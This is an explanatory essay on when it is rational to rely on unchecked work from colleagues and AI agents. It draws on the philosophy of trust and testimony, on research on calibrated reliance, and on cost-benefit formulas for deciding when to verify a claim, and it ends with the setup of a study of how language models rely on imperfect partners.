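# Relying on Human Collaborators and AI Tools Without Checking Their Work

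## Reliance, trust and calibration

Researchers and the journalists who report on their work routinely depend on work they have not checked. A historian takes a date from a colleague's notes, a reporter takes a percentage from a press office, and both now take summaries, figures and citations from AI systems. Philosophers have studied this dependence mostly as trust between people, and engineers have studied it mostly as the use of automation. Both want to know when it is rational, and a small example can introduce the terms they use.

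An editor receives a research memo containing forty factual claims, including dates, sums of money, a quotation and the outcome of a court case. The article that draws on the memo goes to print this evening, and she has time to check five of the claims. The memo could come from a colleague of ten years or from an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and the text could be identical in both cases. Either way, thirty-five claims go to print unchecked. If two of the forty claims are wrong and she picks her five at random, she has only about a 24 per cent chance of checking either of the wrong ones.

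An AI agent runs on a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build an agent. In pre-training, an algorithm runs through billions of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a network whenever the network's output is inaccurate. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer, or answers that they can verify as correct. To make an agent, they add software called scaffolding, which gives the model tools such as a web browser and a memory. A user then states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding,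 Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it, and not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. The editor's agent meets this definition because nobody told it which pages to open, which figures to copy or when to stop.

### Betrayal and disappointment

The editor relies on a claim when she plans or acts on the supposition that it is good. On Richard Holton's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, relying on something happening only requires working around the supposition that it will happen, and one can do that while having doubts. She can feel uneasy about claim seventeen and still rely on it by printing it. Reliance in this sense is an action, and it is the same whichever memo is on her desk.

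Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, Baier observes, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. The same is true of an alarm clock that fails to ring.

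Suppose claim seventeen is false. The damage to the article is the same whether the colleague or the agent supplied the claim. But if the colleague invented it to go home early, he has betrayed the editor, and a printed correction won't settle her grievance against him. If the agent produced an equally baseless figure, she has every reason to be annoyed, perhaps with the company that sold the agent or with herself, but "betrayal" seems the wrong word for what the program did.

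Baier points out that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying, but they now rely on other people's fear of the security guards, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. Similarly, an editor who has stopped trusting a colleague might keep relying on him because she knows he is afraid of losing his job.

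Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance (goodwill for Baier, a commitment for Katherine Hawley), and a few deny that it adds anything. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is just to judge that relying on them carries little risk, so the editor can trust a program as straightforwardly as a person. Paul Faulkner, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance together with the belief that things will turn out well, and it can be disappointed but not betrayed. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, and it can be betrayed. Jones herself draws the boundary more sharply: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." By an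 agent she means something with a will, in a sense broad enough to include firms and government bodies. Software does not meet that definition merely because its makers sell it as an "AI agent".

Engineers use the word "trust" more loosely than philosophers do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is close to Faulkner's predictive trust. Like the philosophers, Lee and See hold that trust and reliance can each occur without the other, which is the point that matters most for the editor. In their model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no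 time to switch it on, and an editor may print a memo they distrust because they have nothing else to print.

Checking a person's work can conflict with trusting them. Someone who asks a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car all the way seems to have stopped trusting the friend. But some precautions leave trust intact. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent who lends a teenager the car buys extra insurance without withdrawing trust. Making five spot checks of a kind the newspaper applies to every memo seems more like buying insurance, while quietly checking all forty claims after telling the colleague that his word was enough seems more like following the car. Nobody has worked out exactly where the threshold lies. The problem does not arise for the agent's memo if the editor only ever relied on the agent, because there is then no trust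 for more checking to take away.

### Trusted to do what?

The editor trusts her colleague to read a company's accounts correctly, but she might not trust him to translate from Portuguese. Russell Hardin describes trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C, which shows that B normally has some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, and so has a researcher who was asked for facts and quietly rewrites the article's conclusion.

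Some philosophers think the three-part form misses something basic. Faulkner points to infants, who seem to trust their mothers with no task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse as being "for" some purpose. They may be right about trust in general, but the three-part form is still the one to use for unchecked work, because a single memo mixes several tasks, and its writer may be good at some and poor at others.

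Trust is the editor's attitude toward her colleague, while trustworthiness is a property he has or lacks regardless of how she feels. It requires both competence and the will to do what he is trusted to do. A colleague may fall short because he is devoted but cannot read a balance sheet, or because he is brilliant but makes up the last ten claims. The editor may also have excellent evidence for trusting someone who does not deserve it. Whether the agent can be called "trustworthy" depends on the disputes above, but the term "dependable" applies to it without argument, and dependability is most of what she needs to know about when deciding what to print tonight.

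### Two rates

Reliance is calibrated when it matches how dependable the source is on the task at hand. The term comes from research on automation, where Lee and See use it to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. They describe cases of both too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

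When one person hands work to another, the corresponding failures are over-reliance, which is accepting work that one should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or rechecking work that one should have accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice, defines both by outcome: people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. These definitions make both failures easy to measure, but they can be unfair to the person relying on the advice. An editor who prints a false claim from a source that is right 99 times in 100 has over-relied by this definition, though she may have acted reasonably. The unfairness matters less over many claims, because the important thing then is how often each kind of mistake happens.

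*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules for lawyers who use AI, reduces the measurement for a given tool and task to how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The table applies these two rates to the editor's memo, using invented numbers. Of the memo's 40 claims, 36 are correct and 4 are wrong. "Rejecting" a claim means striking it out or sending it back.

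| What the editor does | Correct claims accepted (of 36) | Wrong claims caught (of 4) | Right decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every claim | 36 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 36 (90%) |
| Rejects every claim | 0 (0%) | 4 (100%) | 4 (10%) |
| Accepts a random half | 18 (50%) | 2 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Judges claim by claim | 33 (92%) | 3 (75%) | 36 (90%) |

An editor who accepts every claim accepts all the correct ones but catches none of the wrong ones, and one who suspects every claim does the reverse. Accepting a random half is no better overall, and neither is accepting any other share without regard to content. If she accepts a share *p* of the claims regardless of whether they are true, she will on average accept *p* of the correct ones and catch 1 − *p* of the wrong ones, so the two rates add up to 100 per cent whatever *p* is. A sum above 100, such as the 167 in the last row, means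 that she is telling good claims from bad.

Someone who becomes more willing to accept advice, but no better at telling correct advice from wrong, will follow correct advice more often and override wrong advice less often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found nearly this pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. People who saw a fuller display of the advice followed it when it was correct 77.4 per cent of the time, against 67.8 per cent for people who saw only the verdict. They overrode wrong advice 35.4 per cent of the time, against 43.8 per cent.

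The last column of the table shows a weakness of simpler measures. The editor who approves everything and the editor who judges each claim both make 36 right decisions, but the first prints four false claims, while the second prints one and sends back three good ones. Which editor did better depends on how harmful a printed error is. Even so, 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured the accuracy of the final decision. They have similar reservations about two other measures. They note that counting how often people agree with the advice ignores whether the advice was right, and that people asked how much they trust a system may report high trust in one that merely agrees with them.

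In many of the newer experiments, participants answer first, see the AI system's advice, and then may revise their answer. These experiments look only at cases where the participant and the system initially disagreed, because accepting correct advice isn't evidence of reliance if the participant already had the right answer. This improves laboratory studies but suits the editor less well. She has no initial answer of her own on most of the forty claims, which is why she asked for a memo.

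Neither rate accounts for facts the memo omits. The table has no entry for a forty-first fact that would have changed the story, and as Williams points out about legal drafting, nothing in the output shows what is missing.

Both rates are also specific to a particular source doing a particular task. The editor can learn little about this memo from a figure for "AI" in general or for "colleagues", and little about this agent's summaries of court rulings from a figure for its dates. Lee and See call the ability to draw such distinctions functional specificity. It makes Hardin's third term, the X in "A trusts B to do X", measurable.

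The editor cannot compute her two rates this evening because she does not know which four claims are wrong. She has to base her level of reliance on something else, and she has four options. She can weigh the time checking takes, since another hour on the memo may be worth less than the errors it would turn up. She can consider how earlier work from this colleague or this agent turned out. She can also consider whether the colleague has made a commitment, by giving his word or by taking a job that carries the duty to get things right, though it is unclear whether the agent has any equivalent. Finally, she can verify the five claims she has time to look up tonight.

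## Why researchers accept colleagues' work they cannot check

The editor could look up all forty claims in her memo if she had another week, but many researchers rely on colleagues' work that they could not check in a lifetime and, in some cases, could not follow if they tried. The philosopher John Hardwig described this problem in two papers. The earlier one, *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

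### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig's main example is a three-and-a-half-page article from *Physical Review Letters*, submitted in 1983, with 99 authors. They had sent a beam of high-energy photons into a chamber of liquid hydrogen at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, looking for charmed particles, which decay almost at once. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig what this involved. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. To analyse the photographs, the team split into five geographical groups, which measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on about a third of the data.

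No physicist could have done this experiment alone. Even one who lived long enough would have finished long after the result stopped mattering, since Bugg expected another team to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. Many of the 99 physicists did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in their own article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, though less so within particle physics. Of the 42 articles on elementary particles and fields that the journal published in three months of 1983, only five had a single author.

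Hardwig bases his argument about such cases on one formula. Suppose A has good reasons, in the form of evidence, to believe a proposition *p*. B has none of this evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe *p* as well. On his view, B's reasons are unusual because they are not evidence for *p*, only evidence that A has carried out the inquiry that would settle the matter. Learning this does not strengthen the case for *p*, and if nobody in the chain of people B relies on has the evidence, B's belief is unsupported. Some readers will count an expert's word as evidence for *p*. Hardwig thinks most of his argument still holds if they are right, provided they accept that B's reasons depend on A's.

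He allows for the worst case, in which B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot judge A's evidence and may not even understand it. B's belief can still be rational, Hardwig argues, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Thinking for oneself is no way out. Someone who insisted on it across the board would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. B can ask another expert, C, whether A is any good, but that only adds a link to the chain. (How a layperson should choose among experts is a problem that Alvin Goldman later took up.)

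Rational belief may fall short of knowledge, so Hardwig also asks whether people can know something by relying on each other's word. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C takes *m* on A's word and knows that if *m* is true, so is *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that together they imply *p*. E has only D's word for *p*. If there is no other way to establish *p*, and nobody has checked every part of this one, does anyone know *p*?

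Hardwig concedes that a courageous enough epistemologist might say that nobody knows *p*, but then most team research never produces knowledge. If D and E do know *p*, people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. For readers who find that hard to accept, Hardwig suggests treating the community as the knower, so that D and E may say "we know" but not "I know". He leaves the choice to the reader. The choice makes little difference to someone deciding whether to build an experiment on *p*, because whether E knows *p* or only belongs to a community that does, E depends on evidence that A and B are supposed to have and needs some reason to think that they have it.

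In his second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that researchers' reason for accepting such work lies largely in the colleague's character. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science* (2020), Hardwig requires the colleague to be honest about what she believes and about having good reasons for it. She must also be competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. Competence here means knowing what counts as a good reason in her field. Hardwig thinks even this depends on character, because becoming an expert and staying one take self-discipline and persistence. For example, a physicist in Tennessee who puts his name to the charm article assumes, among many other things, that colleagues in Tel Aviv measured carefully even at the end of a long day.

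### The newcomer's first result

Evidence of character takes time to gather, so newcomers are hard to judge. Suppose a biologist joins a research group on Monday, having never worked with anyone in it, and reports on Friday that a certain protein binds to a certain drug.

Philosophers treat reliance on colleagues' unchecked work as a problem about testimony, which means telling someone that something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think that perception, memory and ordinary inference can justify relying on what people say, so a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionists think that testimony justifies belief in its own right, and that a hearer may accept it unless there is some reason for doubt.

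*Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994) sets out the best argument for accepting testimony by default, then attacks it. The argument holds that people gain knowledge from testimony, but hearers generally cannot confirm independently that the speaker is trustworthy. If knowledge required such confirmation, people would know far less than they do, so hearers must have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy. The claim about confirmation looks convincing because a person who wanted to show from her own observations that most testimony is true would first have to set aside everything she had learned from parents, teachers and maps, and would have very little left to check testimony against.

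The same point applies to small children, who learn from what adults tell them. Graham (2018), in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, holds that their beliefs are warranted even though they lack the reasons that reductionists demand. Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, replies that if this objection defeats reductionism, a variant of it defeats the opposing view too. The opposing view lets hearers accept what they are told unless there is reason for doubt, but they must still be able to recognise such a reason. Either way, the biologist's new colleagues are adults who already know a good deal about people and laboratories and can use that knowledge.

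Fricker's case for reductionism starts from the fact that anyone who understands what an assertion is knows that people sometimes lie and often make honest mistakes, especially on some subjects. If a significant share of assertions are false, it isn't rational to believe one merely because somebody made it. She calls the default right to believe "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She thinks the argument that independent confirmation is impossible confuses showing that testimony in general is reliable with showing that a particular speaker is trustworthy in making a particular statement. She agrees that nobody can do the first without circularity, but the group needs only evidence for the second, and it may use other things it has learned from other people to gather that evidence.

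Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a statement if the speaker makes it sincerely and is competent about its content. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely asserted the statement on this occasion, it would be true. To assess trustworthiness, the hearer works out roughly why the speaker said what she did and watches, mostly without conscious effort, for signs that something is wrong. The hearer assumes the speaker is sincere unless such signs appear. Fricker allows the same starting assumption about competence only for everyday matters on which people are nearly always right, such as what they had for breakfast or where they work.

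The two sides therefore disagree about the newcomer. An anti-reductionist would let the group believe on Friday that the protein binds to the drug, as long as nothing suggests otherwise. Fricker would let the group believe that the biologist ran the test on Thursday and left the samples in the second freezer, but not that the protein binds, unless it knows something specific about her skill at such tests. In most laboratories the disagreement has little practical effect, because newcomers arrive with a doctorate, publications and letters of recommendation, all of which Fricker can count as evidence. It would matter for someone who arrived with none of these, but even then an anti-reductionist could say that a difficult subject and an unknown level of skill are themselves reasons for doubt. Fricker replies that a hearer who must watch for reasons to doubt a speaker is already assessing the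 speaker, so little remains of the default right to believe.

Her account has a weakness concerning sincerity. Michaelian (*In defence of gullibility*, 2010) concludes from psychological research on detecting deception that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. If he is right, the group learns almost nothing from how honest the biologist seems in person. This objection does not apply to the biologist's training and earlier results, which bear on her competence and which the group does not infer from her manner.

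### How research groups manage

Susann Wagenknecht studied how scientists in two research groups handle this dependence. Hardwig had described trust in a colleague as at least partly blind, but according to Rolin's reply, *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"* (2014), the scientists in the study wanted some evidence before they trusted a collaborator. They usually got it by working together, so trust grew slowly. Even then, they rarely believed a result on trust alone. They compared it with what they already knew or asked someone else for a second opinion. They questioned the colleague who had produced it and sometimes watched that colleague work. They also relied on peer review and replication. Two groups are a small sample, but Hardwig's physicists behaved in much the same way. A few of the 99 drafted the article, and then the team met to argue about how it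 had analysed the data.

How much such questioning can achieve depends on how much the questioner understands. Wagenknecht's *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A scientist depends on a colleague opaquely if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work or to assess it in any depth. Her dependence is translucent if she has that expertise but has left the work to someone else. Many cases fall between the two. By this test, the physicists who divided up the charm photographs depended on one another translucently, because one group could presumably have measured another's share. They depended opaquely on the people who designed and built the equipment.

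A colleague's character matters less where dependence is translucent. Hardwig observes that peers' bias or bad faith is less of a concern because they "will be found out" when others test their arguments. A layperson cannot test an expert's arguments, so a doubt about the expert's honesty is often decisive for her. The same holds inside the biologist's new group. A colleague who has run binding tests for years can ask to see the raw readings and will recognize a bad one, while the group's statistician has to rely on what people say about the biologist.

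Rolin adds that scientists are right to treat honesty and competence differently. They look for evidence that a collaborator is competent, but they assume the collaborator is honest until they have grounds for doubt. Fricker holds a similar view for a different reason. She assumes sincerity because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, whereas Rolin argues that it is morally wrong to doubt a group member's honesty without cause. If surveys showed that fabrication was common, Fricker would have to reconsider her assumption in laboratories, but it seems Rolin would not.

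### Fear of getting caught

Scientists might also report honestly because they fear the consequences of dishonesty. On what Rolin calls the self-interest account, nobody needs evidence of a colleague's character as long as the scientific community detects cheats and punishes them severely. Researchers would then be like Baier's customers, who no longer trust a shop but keep buying from it because the shopkeeper wants to stay in business. Hardwig considered this account but wrote that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions." He thought better institutions could reduce the need for good character but never remove it.

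Frost-Arnold (2013), in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*, gives the fullest argument against the self-interest account, which assumes that misconduct always comes to light and is always punished. But peer reviewers judge whether a paper is original, clear and well argued, and peer review is not designed to audit every stage of the research. Journal editors and universities can often impose only local discipline. Rolin lists the remaining risks, which are that a collaborator may waste a researcher's time, work sloppily, invent data or take credit for the researcher's ideas.

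Junior scientists are especially vulnerable because they have little power to retaliate against a senior colleague who takes credit for their work. They still collaborate, and Frost-Arnold argues that trust in the colleague's moral motives makes this rational. Juniors therefore look for evidence of a potential collaborator's moral character before they commit. More surveillance is not an easy remedy, because some scientists take heavy monitoring as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to meet the expectations of those who monitor them. A group that relies only on self-interest can thus end up with less dependable members.

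This shows convincingly that sanctions alone cannot explain why researchers accept work they cannot check. It is less clear that moral trust always explains the rest. A junior scientist may join a project because she has evidence that its leader is decent, but she may also join because it was her only offer, in which case she relies on the leader without trusting them.

Torsten Wilholt, as Rolin reports, also points out that a researcher who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, which depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone testing whether a food additive is safe may reasonably demand stronger evidence than someone testing whether a glue sticks. Colleagues who accept the conclusion also accept that judgement, which even an honest researcher can get wrong, and the threat of punishment for fraud does nothing to improve it.

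### "Can and tries"

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) thinks that philosophers of science have overlooked an attitude weaker than trust that would serve just as well. He defines trusting a scientist as being disposed to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports. He requires good reasons rather than truth because he thinks truth is rare in science outside its more mature branches. Someone with the weaker attitude assumes only that the scientist can report on the basis of good reasons and that she tries to. Machery calls this "relying", which is confusing because reliance in Holton's sense already involves supposing that the work is good. Machery's weaker attitude is closer to taking a chance on someone.

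Machery illustrates this point with baseball. Ty Cobb's career batting average of .366 is among the best ever, yet it means that he failed more often than he succeeded. A manager who sends out even his best hitter does not assume that the man will hit and would not bet on it at fair odds. He still has to pick somebody, so he picks players who can hit and who try to. Machery also describes a lost hiker who follows directions from a stranger who is not sure of them. The hiker acts on the directions without trusting the stranger, as he shows by asking the next person he meets. According to Machery, such choices are justified when they rest on real signs of competence and intention. Batting statistics are such signs, but horoscopes are not, and gut feelings mostly are not.

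Machery cares about the difference because trust may turn out to be unjustified, and he quotes an essay that Rosalind Coleman published in *Science* in 2023. A postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, whom she calls John, produced exciting early results. She then stopped reviewing his original data and went on to promote the findings, but John had made the data up. Coleman writes that she had wanted to believe the findings were real, and she calls what he did a betrayal. In Machery's view, she need not give up research or go on trusting people against her better judgement. She can work with her colleagues on the assumption that they can base their reports on good grounds and try to, provided she has good indications that they do.

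That assumption would also have been false of John, who may well have been able to report on good grounds but wasn't trying to. The weaker attitude helps indirectly, because someone who thinks only that a colleague's results might be right has good reason to keep opening the data files, while someone who believes the results has little. Machery's slogan is "Rely on, and verify", and he notes that in cases of scientific fraud collaborators had rarely checked the data sets they received. The reviewing that Coleman gave up was the best chance of catching John.

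The word "tries" also makes motives relevant again. Machery accepts self-interest or habit as a motive where Hardwig wanted honesty, but self-interest can lead a postdoc toward either reliable work or false results, since exciting results help a career until someone finds out they are false. It is not obvious that "tries" means anything when applied to an AI system. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that trust between scientists requires agents who can take responsibility for their actions, and that nobody has yet reconciled this requirement with science done using AI.

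Whether such a weak attitude is enough depends on how a researcher will use the result. It is enough for choosing which of several leads to try in a small pilot experiment, where a failure shows up early and does little harm. Baseball is similar, because everyone in the ground sees a miss and the manager can choose again the next day. The risk is greater when an experiment depends on several earlier results. Suppose it makes sense only if five earlier results are all sound, and that each is sound or unsound independently of the others. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all five are is about 59 per cent. If each has a chance equal to Cobb's average, it is less than 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that all five are sound, each needs about a 99 per cent chance. Colleagues who are able to report on good grounds, and who try to, might have any of these rates.

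The problem is sharper when scientists publish, because by Machery's own standard a scientist's assertion succeeds only if she has good reasons for it. If Coleman had thought only that John's data might be sound, she would not have had good reasons to announce findings that depended on them. She could have announced that the findings followed if the data were sound, which is all that C works out unaided in Hardwig's chain. To announce the findings without that condition, she had to check the data or assume more about John than that he could produce sound data and tried to. She could have checked, because she had reviewed his data before, but most of the 99 physicists could not have checked most of their article. Machery notes that his view is compatible with suspending judgement about what other scientists assert, but a physicist who did that about his co-authors' measurements could have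 asserted the findings only on the condition that the measurements were sound.

In the baseball example, every player in the league can hit and tries to, so that assumption cannot explain why the manager picks Cobb. He picks Cobb for his .366 batting average. Machery does say that people should prefer colleagues who show signs of greater competence, but this only ranks them. Even the best hitter in baseball fails nearly two times in three. A researcher who wants to build on a colleague's result also needs to know how often that colleague is right.

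## When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a colleague's next result depends on how often the colleague is right, how much harm an error would do, how good the check is, and how much effort it takes. Work from a source that is right 95 times in 100 may therefore be worth checking in some cases and not in others. The editor with forty claims can combine these four factors in a short formula.

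Let *p* be the probability that a claim is correct, *L* the loss if a wrong claim is printed, and *c* the cost of a check. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that the check finds an error if there is one. Repairing an error she has found costs *r*, for instance the time it takes to track down the right date. *L*, *c* and *r* can be in pounds or minutes, as long as all three use the same unit.

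If she prints a claim unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If she checks it, she pays *c* whatever happens. With probability 1 − *p* the claim is wrong, and then she either finds the error and pays *r* or misses it and loses *L*. Her expected cost is therefore *c* + (1 − *p*)[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. Comparing the two, checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

Suppose the check catches 80 per cent of errors and costs 20, a printed error costs 1,000, and a repair costs 100. Before the cost of the check, checking a wrong claim saves 0.8 × 900 = 720 on average. The check is therefore worthwhile if the chance of error is above 20/720, or about 2.8 per cent, which means *p* is below about 0.972. At *p* = 0.95, printing the claim unchecked costs 50 on average and checking it first costs 34, so she should check. At *p* = 0.98, the figures are 20 and 25.6, so she should print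 it unchecked.

| Change to the example | Check if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.972 |
| A printed error costs 10,000 | 0.997 |
| The check costs 2 | 0.997 |
| The check costs 200 | 0.722 |
| The check catches 20% of errors | 0.889 |
| A repair costs 980 | Never check |

Raising the stakes tenfold has nearly the same effect on whether a check is worthwhile as cutting the effort it takes by 90%. If a colleague is right 99 times in 100, an ordinary claim of theirs doesn't need checking, but one that could bring a libel suit does. An unreliable check is worth making only on fairly unreliable work. And if fixing an error would do almost as much harm as printing it, for example because the whole article depends on the claim and dropping it would leave the page empty, finding the error prevents too little harm to justify the search.

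Similar reasoning applies to the choice between a quick check and a thorough one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for chains of AI agents in which each works on the previous one's output. A stronger check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the loss from an error times the probability of an error times the increase in the detection rate. At *p* = 0.95, raising the editor's detection rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would save her 0.05 × 0.15 × 900, or 6.75. If reading a whole court judgment costs 20 more than reading the official summary, she should stop at the summary. The paper also notes that checking an agent's input does nothing about errors the agent then makes itself. Similarly, a perfect check of the memo won't prevent the editor's own mistakes when she writes the article.

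The formula assumes that a check never rejects a correct claim, but real checks sometimes do, for instance when the editor looks up a different company with the same name. Suppose her check rejects 5 per cent of correct claims, and that losing a correct claim reduces the article's value by 400. The threshold then falls from 0.972 to about 0.946, so the claim with *p* = 0.95 is no longer worth checking. Even a small rate of false alarms has this effect because nearly all the claims she checks are correct.

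### Five checks for forty claims

The editor has time for only five checks, but more than five claims may pass the test. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers a similar shortage in a system where several AI workers vote on an answer and a separate verifier can overrule the majority. If every check takes the same effort and the total effort is fixed, checking the cases with the largest expected gain first leaves the fewest errors.

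The editor's expected gain from a check is (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *r*), so the claims she doubts most are not always the ones most worth checking. Suppose she is 97 per cent sure of the outcome of a court case, where an error would cost 20,000, and 85 per cent sure of the year a firm opened, where an error would cost 200. With the detection rate and repair cost from before, checking the court case gains about 478 and checking the year gains 12, so she should check the court case even though she doubts it less. This comparison also shows what her time is worth, because making any one check means giving up the gain from the best claim she leaves unchecked.

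Some claims are too doubtful to be worth checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a system that scores each AI answer with a cheap check, then rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores and runs a strong check on the rest. Suppose the score is the probability that the answer is right, a strong check costs 20, accepting a wrong answer costs 1,000 and rejecting a right one costs 200. The best policy is then to reject answers that score below 0.1, accept those above 0.98 and run the strong check on those in between.

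Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, finds the same three bands for researchers deciding whether to ignore, verify or trust a paper. Kuhle bases the probability that a paper is correct on its author's reputation. With the figures just given, a reader ignores authors below 0.1, trusts those above 0.98 and checks the rest. If the cost of checking rises to 100, the reader ignores authors below 0.5 and trusts those above 0.9. At a cost of about 167, the reader stops checking altogether, trusting authors above 0.83 and ignoring the rest.

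Kuhle argues that AI could push research in this direction. If papers become quicker to write but take as long as before to check, more of them compete for the same attention, and checking one means passing over more of the others. Readers then ignore little-known authors and trust established ones without checking their work. The opposite happens if AI speeds up checking more than writing. The model is theoretical and Kuhle does not test it on data, but the editor could see a similar effect in her own work. If her agent can produce ten memos in an evening instead of one, and she can still make only five checks, the share of claims she checks falls from one in eight to one in eighty.

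An editor who has to check everything might wonder why she should use the agent at all. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, a tool is worth using even with full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when it copies details out of documents. The tool isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. Finding the right court ruling might take the editor an hour and confirming it two minutes. But if she asks the agent whether a witness is credible, she can hardly check the answer without going through the testimony herself.

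### Checks that cannot change the decision

If the editor has already cut claim twelve for length, finding out whether it is true would not change the article. In decision theory, the value of information is how much having it improves the expected outcome of what one does next. Information that would not change any choice has no value in this sense.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which someone needs three jobs done in order, the first and last of type X and the second of type Y. A partner will do any of them for free but may fail, while a paid backup always succeeds. For each type of job, there is a 70 per cent chance that the partner is good at it. A good partner succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. After the first job, there is a 40 per cent chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, making the partner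 equally likely to be good or weak at it. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5.

If the partner succeeded at the first job, the probability that they are good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, and the possible software change lowers it to 0.725. The probability that they will succeed at the last job is then 0.735. Giving them that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the price of the backup. If the partner failed the first job, the expected cost is 5.88, so the backup is better.

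Someone who had not seen the partner do the first job would expect a loss of 3.94 from using them on the last one, and would buy the backup for 3.5. Seeing the first job lowers the expected loss on the last one to about 3.27, because 72 per cent of the time it shows that the partner is good enough to use instead. The observation is therefore worth paying up to about 0.23 for. The result of the Y job is worth nothing for this decision. It is quite informative about the partner's ability at Y, but the two abilities are independent and no more Y jobs are coming.

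A check that isn't worth its cost today can still be worth making if more work will come from the same source. Once the editor decides that her agent is right 98 per cent of the time and stops checking, she also stops collecting evidence for that figure. If the company that makes the agent then changes it and *p* drops to 0.90, each unchecked claim costs her 100 on average, compared with 48 if she checked it. She has no way of noticing the drop unless readers complain.

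Spot checks help, though slowly. Checking one claim in twenty adds only 1 to the average cost of a claim, but with *p* at 0.90 a check finds an error just 8 per cent of the time, so she would get through about 250 claims on average before finding the first one. Checking one claim in five would cut this to about 62. How often to check a source she already accepts should therefore depend on how much work she takes from it and how suddenly it might change. (What a given number of successes says about *p* is a problem in its own right.)

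### Language models that test too much

Chu and Huang used tasks like the three-job example to test whether language models rely sensibly on imperfect partners. They wrote 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice, delegating work and responding to alarms. Each scenario involves three decisions in a row and specifies all the rules, probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point.

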